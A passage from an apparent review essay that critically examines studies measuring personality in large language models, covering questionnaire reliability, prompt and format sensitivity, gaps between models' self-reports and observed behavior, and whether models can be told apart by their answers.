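|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.31 (0.44) | 3.77 (0.87) | 4.15 (0.53) | 3.94 (0.75) | 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.15 (0.39) | 4.50 (0.80) | 4.08 (0.48) | 4.19 (0.67) | 0.7 |
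| Extraversion | 3.89 (0.43) | 3.58 (0.82) | 3.55 (0.52) | 3.15 (0.78) | 0.9 |
| Agreeableness | 4.13 (0.38) | 4.30 (0.81) | 4.22 (0.46) | 4.07 (0.65) | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 2.35 (0.42) | 1.48 (0.72) | 2.36 (0.52) | 2.13 (0.73) | 0.8 |

GPT-3.5's scores varied about half as much across settings as scores vary between people, which Huang and colleagues call satisfactory. They also compared the settings that shared one feature, such as a particular language, with all the others. Scores differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of these 135 comparisons. Repeating the test every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024 gave much the same scores, even though OpenAI released a new version of the model in that time.

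They call part of this result "internal consistency reliability", but they measured repeatability. This use adds another meaning to a phrase that already has several. They note that their changes to the questionnaire make it impossible to calculate Cronbach's alpha.

It is harder to see why Huang and colleagues count GPT-4-Turbo among the stable models and describe LLaMA 3.1 8B as less consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied more than LLaMA's on four of the five traits, and on three they varied more than scores do between people.

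A few settings in which the model read the scale in reverse, turning a trait score of $T$ into $6 - T$, could explain much of this. If a model scored 4.7 on conscientiousness in 94.4% of the settings and 1.3 in the other 5.6%, its average would be 4.51 and its standard deviation 0.78, almost exactly GPT-4-Turbo's figures. Huang and colleagues classified 5.6% of its results as outliers. For GPT-3.5, nearly all the outliers came from settings that combined numbered options, a descending scale, and Arabic or Chinese. Comparing one feature at a time would largely hide a problem that appears only when features are combined. Misreadings can't explain everything, though, because they would account for only about a fifth of GPT-4-Turbo's variance on openness.

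The comparison with people is also too lenient. Differences between people show how much personalities vary, whereas the question here is how much one respondent's score moves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, tested 60 people twice, two weeks apart, on a Chinese Big Five questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the trait. With a retest correlation of $r$, one person's score varies around that person's own average by about

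$$\text{SD}_{\text{between people}} \times \sqrt{1 - r}.$$

Using the standard deviations in the table, this comes to between 0.25 and 0.34 points. GPT-3.5's variation of 0.38 to 0.44 is somewhat larger, which is still quite good considering that the 60 people didn't have to switch between ten languages. GPT-4-Turbo's is more than twice as large. (The two studies used different versions of the questionnaire, so the comparison is rough.)

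For Jiang and colleagues' purposes, one useful measure is how often a change of setting would move a score across the midpoint of 3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, GPT-3.5 would fall below 3 on extraversion in about 2% of the settings, and LLaMA in about 42%. Two researchers using different settings could therefore disagree about whether LLaMA is outgoing or reserved.

### Three prompts and reversed options

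Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the 300-item IPIP questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, using prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt had lettered options, another had numbered options, and the third asked only for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". They then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale.

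These are ChatGPT's scores, with the reversed version after the slash.

| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Plain scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 / 4.03 | 3.32 / 3.68 | 2.57 / 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 / 4.05 | 3.30 / 3.62 | 2.53 / 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 / 4.02 | 3.22 / 3.72 | 2.47 / 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 / 3.93 | 3.08 / 3.35 | 2.68 / 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 / 4.02 | 3.20 / 3.75 | 2.52 / 3.55 |

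For each trait, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the 60 answers under one prompt differed significantly from the 60 under another. ChatGPT's answers did in 29 of 30 comparisons. The Llama models' answers did in 19 to 26 of 30, with the largest model showing the fewest differences. The option-order tests they describe compare the reversed prompts with each other, not each prompt with its own reversal, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

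A drop in openness from 4.48 to 2.57 would be very large in a person. But the neuroticism row casts doubt on what the numbers mean. With lettered options, ChatGPT appears extremely outgoing, very organized and very anxious, but Huang and colleagues got an average neuroticism score of 2.35 from what was probably a version of the same model.

Gupta and colleagues don't mention reverse scoring, and their numbers look like raw answers. The clearest sign is that the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, with the lettered options reversed, scored 4.00 on neuroticism with a spread of 0.00, and between 3.92 and 3.98 on the other traits. If these were proper trait scores, the model would have agreed with every relevant item about being anxious and disagreed with every relevant item about being calm. It much more likely answered 4 to nearly all 300 items.

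If so, the study mainly found that the format of the prompt changes how readily a model agrees with statements. Most of this change in response bias would cancel out in the trait scores, because agreeing raises the score on roughly half of the questionnaire's items and lowers it on the others. ChatGPT's openness figures for lettered and numbered options differ by 1.16 points. If every raw answer shifted by that much, the trait score would move by at most 0.23.

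Scoring may also explain the large effect of reversing the plain scale. ChatGPT's two figures add up to between 5.90 and 6.17 on every trait, as they would if ChatGPT agreed to the same degree both times and the researchers didn't convert the numbers to a common direction. The Llama models' figures don't show this pattern, so at least some of the instability must be real.

Huang and colleagues suggest a different reason for the disagreement, that Gupta and colleagues took the most common of 5 or 10 sampled answers. Gupta and colleagues discussed that procedure but did not use it. They ran each model at a temperature of 0.01, which makes sampling several answers unnecessary.

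### Shuffled and paraphrased items

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) tested repeatability on a much larger group of models. Its framework, PERSIST, combines the Big Five Inventory with a 27-item questionnaire about darker traits. The abstract mentions 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, but the methods section lists 29 models, including two Claude models used in only one experiment.

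The researchers presented the 71 items one at a time in a running conversation, in 250 random orders. In a separate experiment, they used 100 paraphrases of every item, which another model wrote and two of the researchers checked. The temperature was 0 in both experiments. For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across the runs.

Larger models gave more repeatable answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for "genuine behavioral consistency". They add that the improvement with size may be partly an illusion, because larger models also gave more extreme answers, and answers near the end of the scale have little room to vary.

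Several changes that might have made the answers more consistent did not. Tosato and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.6, letting the models reason in writing before answering made their answers vary more between runs, although the models usually assigned higher probability to each answer. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference, so the problem isn't only that the items describe human lives.

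Keeping earlier answers in view made answers to paraphrased questions more repeatable in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, and less repeatable in the 19 smaller ones. Item order can matter only when a model sees earlier items, so the shuffling results show the influence of the preceding conversation. They apply to a chatbot in use, but not to studies that used a fresh conversation for every item, such as Meyer and colleagues' main test.

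Paraphrasing an item can also change what it takes to agree with it. "Is talkative" and "Talks a great deal" are close in meaning, but an honest, mildly talkative person might answer 4 to one and 3 to the other. Without people's answers to the same 100 paraphrases, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the models. Wang and colleagues did give people and models the same reworded scales, and report that the models were highly sensitive to wording. Their human volunteers had retest correlations between 0.74 and 0.91 on the original and all three rewordings.

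### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies changed different things, but they also measured different quantities and compared them with different standards.

| Study | Measure | Result | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Standard deviation of the trait score across settings | 0.38 to 0.44 for GPT-3.5 | Differences between people, 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Significance tests on 60 answers per trait | 29 of 30 significant for ChatGPT | No detectable difference |
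| Tosato and colleagues | Standard deviation of single answers across runs | Above 0.3 for the largest models | No stated human figure |

Suppose a model's answer to each item varies by 0.3 from run to run, and the trait score is the mean of nine items. The trait score varies by $0.3/\sqrt{9} = 0.1$ if the items vary independently, and by 0.3 if they rise and fall together. Tosato and colleagues would call this model unstable, but Huang and colleagues would call it very reliable in either case, since they accepted more variation in GPT-3.5.

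Significance tests are stricter still, especially for models whose answers to the same prompt vary little. With 60 answers per prompt and a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of about 0.2 points is enough to be significant. The shift has to be about 0.7 points if the standard deviation is 1.9, as it was for the smallest Llama model on the plain scale. ChatGPT failed nearly every comparison partly because its answers under each prompt were so alike.

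The disagreement is therefore partly about how stable a score must be to support a given claim. A trait score that moves by 0.4 points with the format can support the claim that GPT-3.5 usually describes itself as calm, but not a ranking of two models whose scores differ by 0.2. The same issue arises with item order. Huang and colleagues found that shuffling the items moved GPT-3.5's average scores by no more than 0.17, and concluded that order doesn't matter. But they averaged over 100 settings, and individual answers can change considerably even when the average barely does.

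None of the three studies fully separates a repeatable trait from a repeatable response bias. A better test would estimate the trait and the bias separately under each wording and see which stays the same.

### The vignette test

A trait should also show up in tasks other than questionnaires, and Jiang and colleagues were among the first to test this. They described everyday situations to GPT-3.5 and had it write a short essay about how it would feel and what it would do. For a gathering of strangers, GPT-3.5 wrote about introducing itself and making small talk when its prompt contained an extraverted portrait, and about finding a quiet corner when the portrait was introverted.

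One hundred people recruited online judged the essays. Half read essays written with Jiang and colleagues' portraits, and half read essays from a competing method that searched for effective prompt words. They decided whether each essay showed more or less of the trait than an essay GPT-3.5 had written without a personality prompt. The table shows how often they recognized the intended direction, alongside the earlier questionnaire scores.

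| Trait | Raised: readers correct | Lowered: readers correct | Increase in questionnaire score when raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 77% | 90% | 1.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 73% | 45% | 1.09 |
| Extraversion | 90% | 92% | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 88% | 84% | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 74% | 0.63 |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the portraits clearly changed what GPT-3.5 wrote. The exception is low conscientiousness, which readers recognized no better than chance. The test is weak evidence that questionnaire scores correlate with behavior, though Jiang and colleagues say it affirms this too. The extraversion portrait raised the questionnaire score least but produced the most recognizable essay, while the conscientiousness score rose almost twice as much and the trait was harder to recognize.

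The readers also saw only one essay for each condition. Fifty people reading the same text can establish what it is like, but not whether GPT-3.5 would write similarly in another situation.

More importantly, this test does not measure GPT-3.5's own personality, because the unprompted essay served only as a baseline and nobody rated how outgoing or anxious it was. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless cite the vignette test as additional evidence that personality exists in language models. It supports only the narrower conclusion that a prompt which changes GPT-3.5's answers also changes its essays. This would be true of any model that can follow instructions in two formats, since the answers and essays are based on the same character description.

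### Self-reports and behavior in psychological tasks

To test a model's default personality, researchers have to compare what it says about itself with what it does when the prompt doesn't assign a character. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did this with 12 instruction-trained models. They used the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control, then four kinds of task adapted from psychology:

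- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- Social bias: the model matches names from different social groups with good and bad words.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice, which shows whether the confidence is accurate and whether it is stable.
- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion.

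Han and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction training and found that training made the models' self-descriptions significantly more repeatable on four of the Big Five traits. The answers also became more consistent with each other. Trained models that described themselves as conscientious and calm also described themselves as self-controlled, as people tend to.

Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. That is still well above the 5% expected by chance, so self-reports and behavior may not be entirely unrelated. But just 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%, so knowing the direction in people was no help in predicting it in a model.

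A prompt describing an agreeable character strongly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. In the vignette test, by contrast, prompts changed the essays as well as the scores. This is probably because writing about how one would feel at a party resembles answering a personality questionnaire much more than changing one's mind about a dilemma does.

### When a stated intention predicts behavior

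Kocielnik and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, asked in June 2026 whether the problem was the use of the Big Five. Broad traits are meant to describe people across many situations, so they predict any particular act poorly. The researchers instead used a questionnaire, based on the theory of planned behavior, that asks about intentions and attitudes towards one specific action. The model rated a statement about intending to turn cards over carefully in this card game, rather than one about being a cautious person in general.

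These are the average correlations between the most relevant part of that questionnaire and what the models did.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On three tasks, excluding the implicit bias task, the pooled correlation between questionnaire answers and task behavior was 0.40 across all the models and questionnaire measures tested when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The correlation between people's intentions and their behavior is about 0.47. The most predictive Big Five trait had a correlation of 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three tasks.

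The sycophancy row shows that a single conversation can be misleading. A model that had just stated an intention tended to act on it, but this relationship disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. The self-reports stayed fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two conditions, but the behavior changed because it had depended on the questionnaire being in view. A model could therefore describe itself the same way every time and still behave in ways unrelated to that description.

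In the implicit bias task, behavior was almost perfectly repeatable, but models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice.

Only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations when results for all tasks were pooled. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but didn't restore that correlation in any model that had lost it.

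### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the Big Five predict poorly because they are the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this with 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. After analyzing the 240 agree-or-disagree items, the paper keeps 100 and groups them into five traits.

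The scores were very consistent. Alpha ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across the five traits, and the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between sets of runs.

For the behavioral comparison, the 25 models each responded to 20 ordinary user requests five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

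| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, offers and disclaimers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
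| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Verbosity is the only trait on which the models' descriptions of themselves came close to what people observed. Even there the evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval, based on 25 models, runs from −0.18 to 0.70 and so includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote, with a correlation of 0.12, and seems to reflect padding more than length.

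Guardedness is the most informative failure because human raters agreed most about it. They saw that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' self-reports didn't reflect this. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

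Models' self-reports were inconsistent even between question formats. The questionnaire included 60 short scenarios, each with four possible responses, written to measure the same dimensions as the agree-or-disagree items. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human judges' ratings, a difference that is only just significant. A researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

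### Why consistent answers aren't enough

The standard theory of test scores explains how such a reliable questionnaire can fail so badly. Let $r_{xx}$ be the reliability of the self-reports and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the behavioral ratings. The correlation between the two can't exceed

$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}.$$

For guardedness, the reliabilities are 0.94 and 0.62, so the correlation could have been as high as 0.76, but it was −0.14. High reliability raises the limit on how well answers can predict behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that they predict it at all.

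The same applies to a low item spread. Both statistics use only the answers, so they can show that something systematic produced them, but not whether it was the disposition the items describe or a habit of self-description learned in training. A model trained to describe itself as careful would give consistent answers about caution even if it acted recklessly.

Huang and colleagues make a similar concession about their own results, noting that models might answer consistently but behave inconsistently.

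### Whether people would do any better

In people, too, a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behavior, so defenders of the questionnaires can argue that critics hold models to a standard that humans don't meet.

This is a reasonable objection to some of the rhetoric, but the results for models are worse than it implies. Kocielnik and colleagues made 88 Big Five comparisons, each with about 54 observations, and found only one significant correlation in the expected direction. If the true correlation had been 0.20 in every comparison, they should have found roughly 27.

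The objection also works only for single acts. Averaging many acts removes much of the noise. If each act correlates at 0.20 with a trait, and the acts have nothing else in common, any two of them correlate at 0.04. The average of $k$ acts then correlates with the trait at

$$\frac{0.20\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.04(k-1)}},$$

which is 0.71 for 25 acts. Real acts have other things in common, so the true figure would be lower, but it should still be well above 0.20. The study with the new questionnaire did average its ratings, with a median of 37 per model spread over several requests, and the mean correlation was still only 0.09.

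However, Kocielnik and colleagues' correlations come from comparing one model with itself at different temperatures and under slightly different prompts, whereas the human figure of 0.20 comes from comparing different people. This weakens the test, because a model with a completely stable level of agreeableness would score the same in every condition, leaving no variation in the score for its behavior to correlate with. We might therefore expect a near-zero correlation within one model whether the trait is very stable or absent. The intention questionnaire may have done better partly because it came in opposing versions, such as one favoring caution and one favoring risk, so its answers could vary more.

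The study with the new questionnaire avoids this problem by comparing different models, but it includes only 25. By its own estimate, confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and related models from one developer aren't fully independent.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same questionnaire and the same tasks, then correlate self-reports with behavior across respondents in each group. The tasks would need to be in a separate conversation from the questionnaire, so that a model couldn't follow the answers it had just written. Each respondent should do enough tasks for the average to be reliable. The questionnaire items should be about as specific as the behavior, and people should do at least some of the rating. Researchers would also need to remove response bias from the scores first, because scores that differ mainly in how readily two models agree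 with statements are little help in predicting the models' behavior.

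## Whether the consistency distinguishes one model from another

Suppose three assistants each score 4.2 on agreeableness with an item spread of 0.8, however a researcher words the items. All three pass Jiang and colleagues' criterion, which applies to one respondent at a time. But these scores wouldn't help someone choose between the assistants.

Psychologists expect a trait to distinguish the person who has it from other people. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on narcissism, cites a definition of a trait as "any distinguishable, relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another".

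### Whether a trait has to set its owner apart

The opposing view is that a respondent can have a trait regardless of what other respondents are like. A patient person is still patient if everyone else becomes patient too.

Gordon Allport recognized two kinds of trait. *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?* explains that his "common traits" let psychologists compare people numerically, while an "individual trait" is peculiar to one person and has no distribution across a population. *Psychology’s Misuse of Statistics and Persistent Dismissal of its Critics* traces a similar distinction to William Stern, who argued in 1911 that studying how attributes vary across people can't replace studying the patterns within one person. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Allport didn't object to comparing people on dimensions but thought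 such comparisons missed each person's "distinctive pattern of interaction".

Research using newer methods partly supports Allport. *Idiographic Traits* reports that people have unique personality structures, but that these persist over time in only some people.

The opposing view that a lone respondent could have a trait seems right. But it gives less support to Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses the Big Five. These are common traits, which psychologists found by studying how people differ. To find an individual trait, a researcher would have to observe one model on many occasions without assuming that human dimensions describe it.

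If a model agrees with "Make friends easily", the cause could be the model or the statement. Giving the same statement to other models helps to show which.

### 244 models and four merging traits

The largest such comparison is the July 2026 study of 244 models mentioned earlier. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning whether the items suit what they are supposed to measure. The original human items weren't suitable for language models, but adapted ones could be, and the researchers used the questionnaire that performed best. This makes it harder to attribute the results to items that don't apply to language models, such as those about parties and untidy bedrooms.

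Because only 3% of the variance in scores lay between models, the standard deviation between models was about 17% of the overall standard deviation.

How discouraging this is depends on the other 97%. If it is mostly random variation between runs, researchers can average it away. The mean of $k$ independent measurements would have a reliability of

$$\frac{0.03k}{1 + 0.03(k-1)},$$

which is 0.03 for one measurement and 0.76 for a hundred. If the rest comes mostly from a profile that all the models share, such as high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, averaging won't help much, because the models really are alike.

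Four of the five traits, which are largely separate in people, correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. One trait therefore accounts for about 85% or more of the variance in another, so four separate scores for a model contain little more information than one.

The item spread can't show whether a model's answers agree across traits, because Jiang and colleagues calculate it separately for each trait. Alpaca, their best example, has an average spread of 0.96 within a trait. If all 120 items are treated as one scale from undesirable to desirable, with neuroticism reversed, Alpaca's trait scores and spreads imply an overall spread of 1.00. Its answers therefore agree almost as well across all five traits as within one. For comparison, if people's five trait scores were unrelated and each had a standard deviation of 0.7, the typical person's spread would rise from about 1.03 within a trait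 to about 1.20 across all five.

Similar scores on all five traits from one model don't show that the traits have merged, since a person might also happen to score similarly on all five. But if Alpaca's answers about tidiness and kindness fit the same pattern as its answers about extraversion, its low spread on extraversion is poor evidence of that trait in particular.

The shift towards desirable answers after instruction training could explain the merging of traits as well as the small differences between models.

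### Six characteristics of personality

The same research group had made a broader argument in March. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in language models for six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. They concluded that models do not fully meet any of them.

| Characteristic | What it requires | Assessment for models |
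|---|---|---|
| Internal factors | A disposition within the individual | Mixed evidence, with many researchers doubtful |
| Stability over time | Little or slow change | Too little evidence |
| Consistency over situations | The trait persists in different settings | Scores change with the prompt and the conversation |
| Differences between individuals | Individuals have different profiles | Mostly one shared, desirable profile |
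| Behavioral relevance | The trait influences and predicts behavior | Mixed evidence |
| Descriptive summary | Trait words describe the individual well | Human trait words are a poor fit |

Agreement between answers about one trait is listed under internal factors, as evidence in the models' favor. Internal factors are only one of the six characteristics, and the agreement doesn't settle whether models have it. Consistency over situations is a different requirement, which concerns whether a respondent stays the same when the setting changes.

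The review also cites both Jiang and colleagues' item spreads and Salecha and colleagues' Cronbach's alphas as evidence of "acceptable internal consistency". These are different measures, so the two results support each other less directly than the shared term suggests.

"Fully met" is a demanding standard, and the six failures aren't equally serious. The review finds insufficient evidence on stability over time, so models might still pass a proper test. The evidence against consistency across situations is stronger, but some of it comes from prompts that tell a model which personality to adopt. Acting shy when instructed to counts less against a model having a personality than becoming shy because someone reordered the answer options.

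The objection about descriptive summaries has also weakened slightly. The March paper cites items that make no sense for a model, such as "I leave my belongings around", but the July study found that adapted items can be suitable. The objection still applies to the five traits, though, because they didn't separate even with suitable wording.

Zierahn and colleagues suggest that a model may have stable characteristics that are unlike human personality but would still meet all six requirements. Their candidates include style, adaptability and how strictly a model follows instructions.

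### Ten models' ratings of 100,000 words

The best evidence for such differences comes from a task that doesn't ask models to describe themselves. In the word-rating study described earlier, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten models rate each word five times on each of 14 scales, using a separate prompt for every rating. The researchers then divided model $j$'s rating of word $i$ on repetition $k$ into

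$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\tau_i$ is the models' shared judgement of the word. The model's bias, $\beta_j$, is its general lean towards high or low numbers. Its distinctive judgement of that word is $\iota_{ij}$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise, which differs between repetitions. (Kriegmair and Wulff call the shared judgement "Trait", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means here.)

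Here are two invented models' average ratings of how exciting two words are, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Thunder | Pillow | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Word's mean | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Ratings of "thunder" are 2 points above the overall average, and model A's ratings are generally half a point below average, so A's predicted rating for "thunder" is 7. Its actual average is 8, so its distinctive judgement is +1. A's five ratings contain no noise if all are 8, but they do if they are 7, 9, 8, 7 and 9, which also average 8.

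Shared judgement accounted for 32.1% of the variance and distinctive judgement for 16.9%, which leaves about 51% for bias and noise. To check that the method wasn't creating the distinctive share, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings from models with no distinctive judgements. The analysis found a distinctive share of less than 0.033% in the simulated ratings.

They also tested whether the distinctive judgements formed a pattern. For each model, they left out one scale and predicted its distinctive judgements there from those on the other 13. They then made the same prediction from the judgements of each of the other models. A model's own judgements explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance, on average, as another model's did. These are ratios, so the variance explained could still be small. Explaining 2% instead of 1% would also give a ratio of 2. Still, this result would be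 unlikely if the distinctive judgements were unrelated quirks.

The bias term removes a model's constant lean toward high or low ratings, but another response bias can remain, which is a tendency to use the ends of the scale more than other models do. In the invented example, model A's distinctive judgements are +1 for "thunder" and −1 for "pillow" only because A has this tendency.

However, exaggeration probably explains only a small part of the 16.9%. If the amount of exaggeration varied between models with a standard deviation of 30%, it would contribute about $0.3^2 \times 32.1$, or 2.9 percentage points. Exaggeration also wouldn't explain why a model's own judgements predict its ratings better than another model's do. Exaggerated ratings follow the shared judgement, so another model's exaggerations should predict them about equally well.

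### Identifying a model from its answers

Questionnaires can also reveal individual patterns if researchers look at answers to single items instead of trait scores. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and related attitudes. Each model answered all 157 items five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a new conversation. Models could answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI.

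The researchers trained classifiers on four of the five runs and used them to identify the models in the remaining run. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Information used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Answers to items | 81–83% |
| Which items went unanswered | 67–78% |
| Both | About 84% |
| Trained on English, tested on Chinese | Up to 78% |
| Trained on Chinese, tested on English | Up to 73% |

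Unanswered items were informative because some models left many more of them than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38% of items even after several attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The cross-language results are more impressive than the others because a classifier couldn't succeed just by memorizing how each model responds to one exact prompt.

The models also shared a profile of high fairness and conscientiousness and low dominance. They can still be identified, because small differences add up over many items. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the variance on each item lies between models, the rest is noise, and the differences are independent across items. With one answer, telling two models apart would be barely more accurate than guessing, but with 157 answers it would be correct about 94% of the time.

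However, a classifier can use any difference between models' answers, including response bias. For example, it can easily distinguish a model that always answers 2 from one that always answers 4, even though neither has shown a trait.

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Their classifier identified the right model from a single list 92.7% of the time. A tendency to pick particular numbers can therefore identify a model, but few people would call it a personality. Kriegmair and Wulff make a similar point about an earlier classifier that recognized models from their writing with 97% accuracy, mostly by their characteristic phrases and formatting.

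Moral judgements are a better test because they have more to do with character. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models about short stories in which someone does something questionable. They used up to 105 stories in each of six languages. They asked both whether each act was wrong and whether it was right, and they reversed the order of the answer options. Averaging the answers to these versions cancels a preference for one word or position.

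They then subtracted two averages from each judgement: the models' average for that story in that language, and the model's own average. The remainders showed which stories each model judged more harshly or leniently than the others did. For 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

This is good evidence of stable individual patterns, since it removes both the shared judgement and the simplest response biases. But the number fell to 15 when the models answered in free sentences, which is closer to how people use them, possibly because free sentences produced more all-or-nothing judgements and so left less room for small differences. The models were also harder to tell apart on clear moral violations, which nearly all of them condemned.

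### Individual patterns and conduct

Together, the studies suggest that a model can have a stable pattern of its own that the Big Five doesn't describe. They don't show that it has an individual level of extraversion or agreeableness. Meyer and colleagues' bias share of 81–90% is compatible with such a pattern, because a distinctive reaction to a single item counts as noise in their measurement model.

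The five traits in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* may be another such pattern. None of their 25 correlations with the Big Five was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the largest was 0.53, and 25 models are too few to rule out moderate overlap. The models' self-reports also barely tracked people's ratings of their behavior, so finding better dimensions didn't solve the problem of predicting behavior.

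Nobody has yet shown that the word-rating patterns predict how a model behaves. Kriegmair and Wulff leave that question open, and also whether the patterns persist when a word appears in context. They used one prompt template for most scales, so the patterns might also change with different instructions. Word ratings do have one advantage over self-reports, since training a model to describe itself as kind has no obvious effect on how masculine it rates the word "hammer".

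Models differ in how they act. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) examines how to identify the model inside a coding agent, a system that edits software on its own. Different models working on the same task differed in the order of their actions, whether they checked their edits, and where they put explanations. These habits are closer to conduct than a word rating is, and checking one's work resembles conscientiousness. But identifying a model by its habits doesn't show that its ratings or questionnaire answers would have predicted those habits.

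A direct test would collect word ratings and behavior from the same models. Researchers could make many specific predictions for each model, such as whether one that rates gambling words as unusually exciting also takes more risks in a betting game. Comparing ten models on one overall score wouldn't be enough, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also need to subtract the response the models share in each task, as Kriegmair and Wulff did with the shared judgement of each word. Otherwise, a prediction could succeed just because most models rate the same words as exciting and take the same risks.
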